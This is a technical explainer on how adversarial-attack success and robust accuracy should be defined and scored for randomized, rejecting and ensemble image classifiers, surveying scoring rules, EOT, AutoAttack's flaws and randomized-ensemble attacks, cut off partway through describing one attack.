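# Defining attack success against randomized, detecting and abstaining classifiers

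## What does it mean to fool a classifier, and why do randomness and refusal complicate it?

A classifier is a program that takes an input and returns one label from a fixed list. Research on fooling classifiers has concentrated on neural networks that label images. Networks for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs, choose among ten classes, and networks for ImageNet, a much larger collection, choose among 1,000. A network's clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images it labels correctly.

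A network with high accuracy on unaltered images can still mislabel an image after changes too faint for a person to notice. *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) shows a typical case. The network correctly labels a photograph of a king penguin, but labels it a chihuahua after the attacker adds a pattern so weak that the researchers amplified it tenfold to make it visible in print. The altered photograph is called an adversarial example.

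Painting a chihuahua over the penguin wouldn't reveal a flaw in the classifier, so the rules have to limit the attacker. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) describe the usual way to do this, which is to state the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge in a threat model. They argue that without one, a claim of robustness is either impossible to test or trivial to refute.

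An attacker may aim for any wrong label (an untargeted attack) or one particular wrong label (a targeted attack). The main limit on the attacker's capability is the perturbation budget ε, the largest change they may make to an input, as measured by a stated distance d. If x is an image with true label y and f is the classifier, then x′ is an adversarial example for x when d(x, x′) ≤ ε and f(x′) ≠ y.

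The size of a change to an image depends on the distance used to measure it. Under the ℓ∞ distance, it is the largest change to any single colour value. Under ℓ2, it is the Euclidean distance between the two images, treated as lists of numbers. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard for image classifiers, uses an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet. Colour values run from 0 to 255, so the CIFAR-10 attacker may change each one by at most 8.

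These budgets rest on the assumption that such a small change never alters what people see in the picture, which means a new label must be the classifier's mistake. Carlini and colleagues concede that the setup is "highly limited" and matches real attacks poorly. A malware author, for example, can rewrite as much of a file as they like, provided the program still does its damage. They defend small budgets on the grounds that the definition is exact, and that a classifier that fails against tiny changes will almost certainly fail against a more realistic attacker too.

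The convention is to assume a white-box attacker, who has the network's architecture, its weights and a full description of any defense around it. This follows Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, under which designers assume that the enemy knows the whole mechanism and keep only a small, replaceable key secret. In an adaptive attack, the attacker uses this knowledge to design an attack for the specific defense, instead of running a stock attack with default settings. Carlini and colleagues consider tests against non-adaptive attacks to be of very little use.

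### One verdict per input

Suppose first that f is deterministic, meaning that the same input always gets the same label. For n test images xᵢ with true labels yᵢ, robust accuracy at budget ε is

$$\mathrm{RA}_{\varepsilon}(f)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\min_{x':\,d(x_i,x')\le\varepsilon}\mathbf{1}\big[f(x')=y_i\big]$$

The bracketed term is 1 when the classifier's label is right and 0 when it is wrong. Because of the minimum, image i contributes 1 only if the classifier labels every x′ within the budget correctly. The unaltered image is one of these inputs, so an image the classifier gets wrong without any attack contributes 0, and robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy.

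*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) uses a slightly different condition, f(x′) = f(x), which requires the label to stay the same but not to be correct. A classifier that gives an image the same wrong label before and after the perturbation meets this condition but not the one above.

Either way, for a given f, x and ε, an adversarial example exists or it does not, regardless of the attacker's luck or persistence. Finding out which is hard, because a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, and an attacker who may move each by up to 8 steps in either direction has as many as 17^3072 images to choose from. Random sampling is a poor way to search them. Carlini and colleagues point out that a million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing a failure that occurs one time in a billion.

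Attackers search with gradients instead. They define a loss, a number that grows as the classifier's output moves away from the right label, and compute how it changes with each colour value. Projected gradient descent, the standard method, starts from a random point within the budget, steps in the direction that raises the loss fastest, moves the result back inside the budget if it has left, and repeats, often hundreds of times. Because this search is local, it can get stuck.

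If the attack finds a bad x′, the image is definitely not robust, and anyone can confirm this by running the classifier once. If the attack finds nothing, evaluators count the image as robust, though a better attack might have succeeded. *Get Global Guarantees* (2025) makes the same distinction, defining adversarial accuracy only by whether anyone has found an adversarial example yet. A reported robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the true one. Certification methods prove a lower bound, which is often far below the accuracy measured under attack.

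In practice, the upper bound can be very tight or worthless. The best CIFAR-10 model on the leaderboard that Croce and colleagues describe, an entry from March 2021, scored 66.58% under AutoAttack, a fixed bundle of four attacks, and 66.56% once the model's developers added another. By contrast, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defenses from a single machine learning conference and found that seven worked mainly by spoiling the gradients that attackers follow. Its attacks broke six of these completely and the seventh in part. Two years later, *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) broke all thirteen of the newer defenses it examined, though the designers of nearly all of them had run their own adaptive evaluations. A defense's reported robustness therefore depends on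 how hard somebody tried to break it, even when everyone agrees on what success means.

### A classifier that draws random numbers

The penguin example comes from a paper in which Xie and colleagues propose a simple defense that adds two random steps before an unmodified ImageNet network. The first step rescales a 299-by-299 image to a random size between 299 and 330 pixels. The second places the result at a random position on a 331-by-331 canvas and fills the border with zeros. Together they give 12,528 possible arrangements. The defense is meant to work because an attacker tunes the perturbation to exact pixel positions, which a new arrangement disturbs.

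Such a classifier is a function f(x; r), where r is a random draw (here the size and position) from a distribution R. It draws a new r for every query. A white-box attacker knows R but not the r that the next query will use. Carlini and colleagues consider it fair to keep r secret, because each draw is replaceable and past queries reveal nothing about the next draw. They would not accept keeping secret one fixed random vector that the defender adds to every output, since an attacker could recover it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one.

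The condition f(x′) ≠ y no longer has a single truth value. What an altered image has instead is a fooling probability:

$$p(x')=\Pr_{r\sim R}\big[f(x';r)\neq y\big]$$

Suppose, for simplicity, that all 12,528 arrangements are equally likely and that an altered penguin image gets a wrong label under 3,132 of them. Its fooling probability, p(x′), is then 0.25, and the definition doesn't specify whether the image is an adversarial example. This problem doesn't arise for a deterministic classifier, because p(x′) is always 0 or 1.

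In practice, an altered input often has an intermediate probability of fooling a randomized classifier. In *On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples* (2018), Sharad, Truong and colleagues took 100 altered images of handwritten digits for each attack and estimated how often each image fooled a defended classifier. Without randomness, every image either always succeeded or always failed. When they added random noise to the pixels, many images succeeded only some of the time. They conclude that a "set of adversarial examples" stops making sense for randomized classifiers, and they score attacks using a game whose outcome is random.

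RobustBench, the benchmark by Croce and colleagues, accepts only deterministic classifiers, partly because random ones make gradient attacks unreliable and partly because, in their words, "even the definition of robust accuracy differs". Researchers who evaluate random defenses need a rule for turning p(x′) into a verdict, and they have used several. Xie and colleagues ran their defense three times and reported the average accuracy. The choice affects the results. In *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (2026), for example, re-running the validation step on altered images from an earlier attack gave substantially higher robust accuracy than was originally reported for that attack.

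A large number of possible draws is not much protection in itself. Xie and colleagues thought it computationally impossible for an attacker to take all 12,528 arrangements into account, and tested against attackers who used one arrangement or a small group of them. Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over a sample of arrangements at each step, a method called expectation over transformation (EOT), and reduced the defense's accuracy to 0% at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031 (about 8/255). An image that fools the classifier under a moderate number of arrangements tends to fool it under the rest.

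Randomness also gives the attacker a reason to submit the same image more than once, because the label may change, whereas a deterministic classifier would return the same label every time. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, study an attacker who simply resubmits the same image, needs no gradients and sees only the returned label. The penguin image with a fooling probability of 0.25 will probably fail on any one submission, but will more likely than not succeed at least once in three.

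### A classifier that withholds its label

Some defenses let the classifier f output ⊥ instead of one of the C classes. Any ⊥ is a rejection, meaning that f gives no label.

Feature squeezing, as Sharad and colleagues describe it, is a detector that rejects inputs when they look tampered with. The defense makes a simplified copy of the image, for instance by cutting each colour channel from 8 bits to 4 or 5, or by replacing each pixel with the median of its neighbours. The network processes both versions. The two outputs should nearly agree on an unaltered photograph, since the fine detail hardly affects the network's output. An adversarial perturbation often relies on that detail, so the defense rejects the input when the outputs differ widely.

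Randomized smoothing can reject an input for a different reason. It adds fresh random noise to each of many copies of the input (100 is a typical number), runs the network on all of them and returns the most common label. If the vote is too close, it can return ⊥ instead. This kind of rejection, called abstention, reflects the classifier's lack of confidence, and an innocent but blurry photograph can cause it as easily as an attack can.

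When a classifier can output ⊥, f(x′) ≠ y can mean either that it labeled the penguin a chihuahua or that it declined to label it. The robust accuracy formula treats both the same way. Whether it should depends on how harmful a refusal is, which no formula can determine. The fooling probability p(x′) will therefore count only wrong labels. When ⊥ is a possible output, p(x′) is the chance that f(x′; r) is neither y nor ⊥. This distinction matters for randomized smoothing, because the same altered image can get the right label on one query, a wrong one on the next and ⊥ on a third.

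Rejection also creates a loophole, because a classifier that returns ⊥ for every input never gives a wrong label. To close it, *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) gives a defense credit for rejecting altered versions of an image only if it labels the unaltered image correctly. Carlini and colleagues ask for a curve that shows how accuracy on unaltered images falls as the rejection threshold becomes stricter. They add that in some applications a classifier may reject adversarial inputs but must still label ordinary noisy ones.

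### What the attacker is after

No single definition of a successful attack fits every use of a classifier, because attackers want different things from different classifiers. Carlini and colleagues say, for example, that a spam detector and a self-driving car's vision system call for very different evaluations.

An impostor trying to get past a login system that recognises faces needs only one success. If the classifier is random, the attack succeeds if any attempt gets through, so the number of attempts the system permits is part of the threat model. Login systems already limit attempts at secrets such as PINs. NIST, the US standards agency, requires a device that takes a PIN to be disabled after no more than 10 consecutive failed attempts. Refusing a login does the defender little harm, because the impostor stays out and a genuine user who is refused tries again or types a password.

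A spammer sends messages in bulk and does well if a quarter of them reach an inbox, but gains almost nothing if only one in a million does, so the average success rate is the natural measure. The spammer benefits only when the filter lets spam through, not when it blocks a legitimate email. A filter that refuses to classify a message, returning ⊥, still has to do something with it. If it delivers the message, the attack succeeds. If it holds the message for a person to check, somebody has to pay for that labour, and a spammer who can trigger enough refusals may make the filter too expensive to run.

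The car is the hardest of these cases for a defense that relies on refusing. When the classifier abstains on a possible stop sign, the car still has to brake, carry on or hand control to a person who may not be paying attention. An attacker who wants to cause a sudden stop could therefore succeed by causing a refusal (⊥). Repetition also works differently, since the camera sees the same sign in many successive frames and one wrong label may do no harm if the surrounding frames are labeled correctly. Carlini and colleagues doubt that many people have a financial motive to attack cars this way, but they see the adversary as a tool for finding the worst case that ordinary randomness on the road might eventually produce. For that purpose, a rare failure matters even if nobody is trying to cause it.

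## When the classifier answers at random, how often must an attack fool it?

Researchers have at least five ways to combine a test set's fooling probabilities into one robustness figure, and the results can differ by tens of percentage points on the same images. Suppose the test set has n images. Let x′ᵢ be the altered version of image i that the attack selects, yᵢ the image's true label, and pᵢ = p(x′ᵢ) the fooling probability. Assume for now that the classifier always returns a label.

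### Five scoring rules

Single-draw scoring runs the classifier once on each final image and counts the correct labels. With a fresh random draw rᵢ for each image, the score is

$$S=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big[f(x'_i;r_i)=y_i\big]$$

Sharad and colleagues build their formal definition of attack success on this rule. Average robustness replaces the outcome of the single run with its probability:

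$$A=1-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}p_i$$

Evaluators rarely know pᵢ exactly, so they estimate it by running the defense repeatedly on the same altered images. Xie and colleagues made three runs and Sharad and colleagues made 200. In *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022) made ten. They studied defenses that apply a random series of changes to each image, such as blurring, added noise and rotation, before classifying it.

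Any-of-N robustness runs the classifier N times on each image and gives credit only if every label is correct:

$$W_N=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\prod_{j=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big[f(x'_i;r_{ij})=y_i\big]$$

If the draws are independent, image i gets this credit with probability (1 − pᵢ)ᴺ. The rule suits the attacker Lucas and colleagues study, who resubmits an image until it fools the classifier. Sitawarin and colleagues call it "perhaps more realistic in some settings" but leave it outside their threat model.

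Majority-vote robustness gives credit if the most common of K labels is the correct one:

$$V_K=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\Big[\operatorname{mode}\big(f(x'_i;r_{i1}),\dots,f(x'_i;r_{iK})\big)=y_i\Big]$$

Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022), in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, take a vote over 500 runs on each image in their main experiments, but they treat the vote as part of the defense rather than as a way of measuring it.

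The last rule sets a fixed threshold τ on the fooling probability:

$$T_\tau=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big[p_i\le\tau\big]$$

Evaluators seldom use it in this pure form, though Sharad and colleagues come close. They attacked 100 ImageNet images and recorded how many iterations the attack needed to raise the average probability of the attacker's chosen label to a given level. Without randomness, the average reached 0.8 in fewer than 20 iterations. Their own defense adds random noise and then reduces the colour depth. Against it, reaching even 0.6 took about 45 iterations with noise of up to a tenth of the brightness range, and about 140 with twice as much noise. This is not a threshold for each image, because the average can reach 0.6 while many images stay far below it.

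Checking a strict threshold also takes many runs. If an image gets the correct label on every run, the evaluator needs 299 runs to conclude with 95% confidence that its fooling probability is below 1%.

### Which rules are stricter

Suppose an evaluator runs the classifier N times on each altered image and scores the same N labels under both any-of-N and the majority vote. An image counts as robust under any-of-N only if all N labels are correct, and then the most common label is correct too. Any-of-N robustness therefore never exceeds majority-vote robustness. It can be much lower, because an image with six correct labels out of ten counts as robust under the majority vote but not under any-of-10.

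Any-of-N robustness can't exceed average robustness over the same N draws. An image labeled correctly on all N draws adds the same amount to both scores, while any other image adds nothing to the any-of-N score but may add to the average. Extra draws can only remove images from the any-of-N count, so the score never rises as N grows. At N = 1 it equals the single-draw score. These results hold only when the scores use the same draws, because chance can reverse a small gap between scores from separate draws.

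Majority-vote robustness V can be higher or lower than average robustness A. With two labels and a fooling probability of 0.4 on every image, A is 60% and a vote over many runs gives a V of 100%. With a fooling probability of 0.6, A is 40% and V is 0%. When the vote is wrong on an image, the correct label has won at most half the runs, so V is at least 2A − 1 when both are measured on the same draws. A defense with 90% average robustness therefore has at least 80% majority-vote robustness.

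With more than two labels, the fooling probability alone doesn't determine which label wins a vote. Suppose the classifier returns the correct label on 40% of runs and each of three wrong labels on 20%. The fooling probability is 0.6, yet the correct label wins. If an attack instead produces one wrong label on 55% of runs and the correct label on the rest, the fooling probability falls to 0.55, but the wrong label wins. An attacker trying to beat a vote can therefore do better by pushing every run towards the same wrong label.

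### Three images, five answers

The table shows the credit for three altered images with fooling probabilities 0.1, 0.3 and 0.9, assuming that the wrong answers for each image all fall on the same label. Where the outcome is random, it shows the expected credit.

| Rule | p = 0.1 | p = 0.3 | p = 0.9 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single draw | 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 | 0%, 33%, 67% or 100% |
| Average | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 57% |
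| Majority vote, many runs | 1 | 1 | 0 | 67% |
| Any-of-10 | 0.349 | 0.028 | almost 0 | 13% |
| Threshold τ = 0.2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 33% |

An evaluator could truthfully describe these images as 67% robust or 13% robust. Average robustness also doesn't determine the other scores. If all three images had a fooling probability of 0.433, average robustness would still be 57%, but robustness would be 100% under majority vote and only 0.3% under any-of-10. With fooling probabilities of 0, 0.3 and 1, the average is again 57%, but robustness is 67% under majority vote and 34% under any-of-10.

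A reader can't work out any-of-10 robustness from a published average, because the any-of-10 figure depends on whether the failures are concentrated on a few images that nearly always fail or spread thinly over many. Sharad and colleagues plot an estimated probability for each of their altered images, which is enough to calculate all of these scores if the wrong answers agree.

### What a single run measures

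If the altered images are fixed before the scoring run, single-draw scoring gives an unbiased estimate of average robustness. Each image gets the correct label with probability 1 − pᵢ, so the expected score is exactly A. For the three images above, A is 57%, but a single run can only score 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%, with probabilities of 3%, 31%, 60% and 6%, respectively.

The noise shrinks as the test set grows. For n images, the standard deviation of the single-draw score is at most 1/(2√n), which is 1.6 percentage points for 1,000 images. Averaging ten runs lowers that limit to 0.5 points. Sitawarin and colleagues used 1,000 images and ten runs, and their 95% confidence intervals in the main comparison of attacks range from ±0.34 to ±0.85 points. They generated the altered images once and reran only the defense, so these intervals leave out variation from the attack's random choices and from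 the selection of the 1,000 images.

The estimate becomes biased when the attack chooses its image by watching for an error and the evaluator then counts that same error. Suppose an attack tries up to 100 slightly different versions of a picture, each with a fooling probability of 0.05, and stops as soon as the classifier gets one wrong. The attack will record an error with probability 99.4%. An evaluator who counts that error will conclude that the attack almost always succeeds on this picture, though the version it returned fools a new run of the classifier only 5% of the time.

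Running the classifier again on the returned version fixes that problem but reveals another. The new run gives an unbiased estimate for this version of the picture, but the search stopped after a lucky draw, without looking for a version that fools the classifier reliably. The score now overstates how well the defense would do against the strongest attack.

### One submission for each image

Cryptographers often define security as a game with exact rules, in which a system is secure if no adversary wins much more often than it would by chance. Sharad and colleagues use such a game to define success against a randomized classifier. Their game, which they call evasion under chosen-sample attacks, works as follows.

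The adversary receives a perturbation budget ε, a set of unaltered images, a number M of submissions and as much of the classifier's code as the threat model permits. It may run the classifier on any input as often as it likes. Each submission consists of an original image x, an altered version x′ and a target label. The game checks that the adversary hasn't already submitted an altered version of the same x, runs the classifier once on x′, and adds a point if the output is the target label and the perturbation is within the budget. After M submissions, it returns the number of points divided by M.

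The adversary gets only one submission for each starting image. Changing a few pixels of a successful image usually produces another successful image, so an adversary allowed more submissions could raise its score with near-copies of its best result. The limit also rules out persistent attacks, because the adversary may practise in private but only one attempt counts.

The result is a random variable because it depends on the classifier's draws and on any random choices by the adversary. For a fixed set of submissions, its expected value is the mean fooling probability or, if the attack is targeted, the mean probability of getting the target label. A single play of the game is therefore single-draw scoring, and the long-run average of many plays gives average robustness. Because of this randomness, Sharad and colleagues ran their experiments 200 times. They call a defense effective if it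 greatly lowers the adversary's success rate or greatly raises the budget needed to reach the same rate.

The win condition in the untargeted version of the game works badly for random classifiers. The adversary wins when the label of x′ differs from the classifier's label for x, rather than from the true label, and the classifier's label for x is now random too. Suppose the classifier mislabels a certain unaltered image 10% of the time, always with the same wrong label. An adversary that submits the image unchanged wins whenever the classifier's two runs disagree, which happens 18% of the time. If the game used the true label instead, the adversary would win 10% of the time.

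### Searching for an image that fools most draws

An attacker who tunes an image against one random draw often produces something that fails on the next. EOT, which Athalye and colleagues used to break the random resizing defense, avoids this by searching for an image that does well on average. Write s(x′; r) for the scores that the network gives each class under draw r, and L for the loss computed from them. The attacker tries to solve

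$$\max_{x':\,d(x,x')\le\varepsilon}\;\mathbb{E}_{r\sim R}\Big[L\big(s(x';r),\,y\big)\Big]$$

The search is ordinary projected gradient descent, except in how it chooses the direction of each of its k steps:

1. Take m new random draws from R and run the defended network on the current image under each of them.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss for each run.
3. Average the m gradients, and move the image in the direction of the average.

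The averaging works because the gradient of an expected loss is the expected value of the gradient. The average of m sampled gradients therefore equals the true gradient in expectation, and it becomes less noisy as m grows.

Gao and colleagues measure the computation such an attack uses by its total number of gradient computations, k × m, so 100 steps with one draw each count the same as one step with 100 draws. Their experiments suggest that the extra draws often help little. Against the random resizing and padding defense of Xie and colleagues, the original EOT attack took 1,000 steps with 30 draws each. Gao and colleagues also reached a 100% success rate with 200 steps and one draw per step, which is 1/150 of the computation. Even with one draw per step, the attack exposes the image to many arrangements, because each step uses a new draw.

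EOT targets average robustness indirectly, through a substitute loss. If the loss were 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a correct one, the expected loss would equal the fooling probability p(x′). That loss is flat almost everywhere, which makes it useless for gradient search, so attackers use smooth losses instead. The expected smooth loss can rise while the fooling probability stays the same, for example when runs that were already wrong become more confidently wrong.

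If each attempt gets an independent draw, N submissions of the same image succeed at least once with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ, where p is the image's probability of fooling the classifier on one attempt. This rises with p, so the image that is best for one attempt is also best for ten. This result qualifies Sitawarin and colleagues' expectation that the best attack under an any-of-N rule would look very different from EOT.

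With ten attempts, the attacker doesn't have to search as far, because an image that fools the classifier with probability 0.3 succeeds at least once 97% of the time. The smooth loss also becomes a worse guide. It can favour an image that brings every run close to an error over one that causes errors on a tenth of the runs. An attacker who follows it then gives up a 10% chance of success with one attempt and a 65% chance with ten.

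A second mismatch appears when the defense combines several runs before it answers. The defense that Sitawarin and colleagues tested takes 20 random draws, converts the network's raw scores (logits) into probabilities for each draw, averages the probabilities and returns the class with the highest average. Standard EOT computes a loss for each draw and averages the losses, but the label depends on the averaged probabilities.

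They compared the alternatives on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, with an ℓ∞ budget of 16/255. With 200 steps and 20 draws per step, standard EOT left accuracy at 76%. Averaging the probabilities before computing the loss lowered it to 69%. Averaging the logits, with the gap between the highest wrong logit and the correct one as the loss, lowered it to 62%.

With further changes to the gradients and to how the search builds momentum, the paper's strongest attack cut accuracy to 6.34%, against 70.79% for the standard EOT baseline under the same scoring rule. An average over ten careful runs therefore gives very little information about a defense if the search for the attack was weak.

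Carlini and colleagues recommend checking for this kind of failure by fixing the defense's randomness to one value and attacking the resulting deterministic classifier. If the attack still fails, it is probably faulty. Once it succeeds, the evaluator can gradually restore the randomness and check that the success rate starts to fall.

### When the search stops

An attack's rule for when to stop working on an image contains its own definition of success. AutoAttack, the bundle of four attacks behind the RobustBench leaderboard, saves time by ending an attack on an image once the classifier gets it wrong. This works against a deterministic classifier, which will give the image the same wrong label every time. If the classifier is randomized, the search may have stopped at a version of the image that fooled it only once, by luck.

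Sitawarin and colleagues show how much this matters on their Imagenette defense, which labels 89.04% of unaltered images correctly. They attacked it with the standard version of AutoAttack, using ten draws per gradient. The defense's accuracy was 85.46% when they reran it on the final images, but 77.34% when they counted an image as misclassified if the classifier had erred on it at any point during the search.

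The lower figure resembles any-of-N robustness, except that the image keeps changing and the length of the search determines N. Sitawarin and colleagues reject it because their threat model concerns average accuracy. But even the lower figure is far above the 6.34% that their own attack reached, so AutoAttack did badly by either measure.

AutoAttack also has a version for randomized defenses, called "rand", which uses only two of its attacks and averages gradients over 20 draws. It did worse. Accuracy was 83.83% when any error during the search counted as a success, and 88.62% on fresh runs, which is almost the same as the accuracy without any attack.

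Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification*, traced the problem to specific lines of the "rand" version's code. The program chooses its final image from the original and the results of its attacks, and accepts a candidate if the classifier mislabels it in one evaluation. It can even keep the original if the classifier happened to mislabel it. When run again on the chosen image, the classifier often gives the correct label, so the defense looks more robust than it is.

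Their fix tests each candidate 20 times and keeps the one the classifier gets right least often. On three defenses that use an image-generating model to clean up the input, the fix lowered the reported ℓ∞ robust accuracy by 6 to 11 points.

Testing each candidate 20 times reduces the role of luck but does not remove it. If 100 candidates each have a fooling probability of 0.05, there is about an 80% chance that at least one of them fools the classifier on four or more of its 20 runs and so appears to have a fooling probability of 0.2 or higher. The evaluator should therefore score the chosen image on new draws, not on the 20 used to select it.

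Carlini and colleagues give the generally good advice to run several attacks and score each image by whichever attack does best on it. With a randomized classifier, this can also be misleading if the evaluator judges each attack by one run. Ten useless attacks that all leave the fooling probability at 0.05 will together appear to break the image 40% of the time. The evaluator has to compare the attacks by their estimated fooling probabilities instead.

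### Votes inside the defense and votes in the measurement

A majority vote can be part of the defense or part of the measurement, and the two lead to different claims. When it is part of the defense, the deployed system runs the network n times for each query and returns

$$F(x)=\arg\max_{y}\;\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big[f(x;r_i)=y\big]$$

The voted classifier F has its own fooling probability, usually much closer to 0 or 1 than that of a single run. Suppose a defender classifies each of the three images from the table by a vote of 101 runs. The images with single-run fooling probabilities of 0.1 and 0.3 now fool the system less than once in 10,000 queries, and the image at 0.9 fools it almost every time. Any-of-10 robustness rises from 13% to 67%, so the vote gives real protection against repeated attempts, but each query now takes 101 network runs.

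An evaluator can also apply the vote to 101 runs of a classifier that answers each query with one run, and report 67%. The classifier's users don't get the vote. They see correct labels on 57% of queries, and an attacker with ten attempts at each image succeeds on 87% of images.

The vote inside the defense does make its output less random, which helps a white-box attacker. An attacker who can raise the second image's fooling probability from 0.3 to 0.6 will win the vote about 98% of the time, so the 67% holds only for those altered images. Sharad and colleagues tested one voting defense, Region-Based Classification, without its vote, arguing that an attacker could aim to fool a majority of the samples and that the results would be the same.

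According to Gao and colleagues, the number of votes typically depends on how much randomness the defense contains. One run is enough for most defenses with few possible draws, random cropping uses 30, and defenses with far more randomness use 500 or more. Gao and colleagues use 500 votes throughout their main experiments for consistency. They apply the vote when the defense makes its prediction, but compute the attack's gradients from the classifier without the vote.

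The experiments of Sitawarin and colleagues contain both layers. Their defense combines 20 runs of the network into each answer, and their measurement averages the results of ten such answers for every altered image, so each reported figure rests on 200 network runs per image. If a paper said only that its results were "averaged over random draws", readers could not tell which layer was averaged.

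A defense can also average the network's scores instead of counting votes, which may change the label. Suppose the probability of penguin is 0.55, 0.55 and 0.05 in three runs, and chihuahua has the rest. Penguin wins the vote two to one, but its average probability is only 0.38, so averaging the probabilities gives chihuahua. Sitawarin and colleagues chose averaged probabilities for their defense after finding that majority voting had poor accuracy on unaltered images and averaged logits had poor robustness.

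*Where Does the Robustness Come from?* (2020) examines a defense made of many networks, each trained on images altered by one of 72 transformations. The defense can combine the networks in five ways, including picking one at random, taking a majority vote, averaging their probabilities and averaging their logits. Picking one at random makes the defense a randomized classifier with a fooling probability. If the transformations are fixed, a vote over all the networks gives each input a single prediction, so the ordinary definition of robust accuracy applies.

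Published defenses can be ambiguous about how they combine predictions. Sharad and colleagues say the random cropping defense averages the network's predictions over 30 crops, while Gao and colleagues say it takes a majority vote over 30 crops.

Gao and colleagues list another way to combine runs, called match all, in which the defense returns a label only if all n runs agree on it and otherwise rejects the input. They decided against it because even unaltered images rarely meet this condition. An image with a 0.1 probability of getting a wrong label on each run would be rejected 65% of the time at n = 10. Match all also differs from any-of-N scoring in how it treats disagreement. If nine of ten runs give the correct label and one gives a wrong label, any-of-10 scoring counts the attack as a success, whereas a match-all defense returns ⊥ (rejection), which is not a wrong label.

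## Does the attacker choose the input before or after the random draw?

The fooling probability p(x′) describes an attacker who settles on an altered image first and only then faces the classifier's random draw r. All five scoring rules above share this order, because each one scores a fixed x′ on fresh draws. An attacker who learns r first can pick a different image for every draw. For an image x with true label y, the best success rates of the two attackers are

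$$C(x)=\max_{x':\,d(x,x')\le\varepsilon}\;\mathbb{E}_{r\sim R}\Big[\mathbf{1}\big[f(x';r)\neq y\big]\Big]$$

$$I(x)=\mathbb{E}_{r\sim R}\Big[\max_{x':\,d(x,x')\le\varepsilon}\mathbf{1}\big[f(x';r)\neq y\big]\Big]$$

For the committed attacker, C is the highest probability of fooling the classifier with any single image within the budget. For the informed attacker, I is the share of draws for which some image within the budget gets a wrong label. I is never smaller than C, because the informed attacker can always submit the committed attacker's best image and can switch to another on draws where that image fails.

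C is the right measure only if the defender draws r after the image arrives and the attacker can neither see nor influence it. *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification* (Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues, 2023) makes this assumption. *Learning Randomized Algorithms with Transformers* (2024) calls this kind of attacker an "oblivious adversary".

If the random numbers leak, or the attacker can predict the generator's next output, I applies instead. A defender who draws r once and reuses it has the protection of C only until the attacker works out r. Computing r from the image with a published formula gives the attacker a stronger position than knowing the draw, because they can make small changes to the image until it produces a convenient r.

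### Two classifiers and a coin

Suppose network f₁ mislabels the penguin photograph only if pixel A becomes at least 5 steps brighter, and network f₂ only if pixel B does. The attacker has an ℓ2 budget of 6 steps. Brightening either pixel by 5 steps is within the budget, but brightening both by 5 steps changes the image by √(5² + 5²) ≈ 7.07 in ℓ2 norm, which exceeds it. The attacker can therefore fool either network, but no single image within the budget fools both.

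If the defender always uses f₁, or always uses f₂, the attacker always succeeds. If the defender flips a fair coin for each query, a committed attacker has to guess which pixel to brighten and succeeds half the time, so C = 1/2. An informed attacker sees the coin first, brightens the matching pixel and always succeeds, so I = 1. A biased coin helps less, because the committed attacker can target the network more likely to be used.

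The distance measure matters too. With an ℓ∞ budget of 6, either attacker could brighten both pixels at once, so the coin would be useless.

Gnecco Heredia and colleagues call the difference I − C the matching penny gap, after the game in which one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. They prove that a randomized classifier's error rate under committed attack equals the average error rate of its members, each attacked separately, minus the average gap over the data. In their most extreme example, infinitely many linear classifiers each err at a single, different point on the edge of the budget. At most one of them misclassifies any given image, so C is 0, while I is 1.

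The informed attacker's success rate on a mixture is the average of its members' failure rates, so no mixture can be more robust against that attacker than its best member.

### A claimed gain of 15 points

Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020) proposed a randomized defense called Boosted Adversarial Training (BAT) in *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*. They trained one network on adversarial examples made against it as it learned (adversarial training), then trained a second in the ordinary way on images that fool the first. For each query, the defense picks one of the two at random, favouring the first. On CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, they reported 55% robust accuracy, compared with 42% for a single adversarially trained network.

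Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, rebuilt the defense with several kinds of network and at first also found gains of about 15 points. With ResNet-20, a small network, the pair scored 61.10% and the single network 45.66%. Both teams had attacked the pair with gradients of the average loss, as EOT does. They could compute the average exactly because there were only two networks with known probabilities, so sampling noise can't explain what went wrong.

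In the two-pixel example, suppose each network's loss grows in proportion to the brightness of its own pixel. The average gradient then points halfway between the two directions, and the attack ends at the edge of the budget with both pixels 4.24 steps brighter. That image fools neither network, although brightening pixel A alone would have fooled f₁. Dbouk and Shanbhag prove that, for linear classifiers, every step of the averaged attack targets an auxiliary classifier that may not be in the ensemble. Searching harder for a high average loss, with random starting points and ten restarts, didn't help either. It left 62.95% accuracy on the ResNet-20 pair, slightly more than the plain version did.

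Their own attack, called ARC (Attacking Randomized ensembles of Classifiers), takes the networks one at a time:

1. Start with the network that the defense picks most often.
2. Approximate that network as linear around the current image, find its nearest decision boundary, and bend the perturbation towards it.
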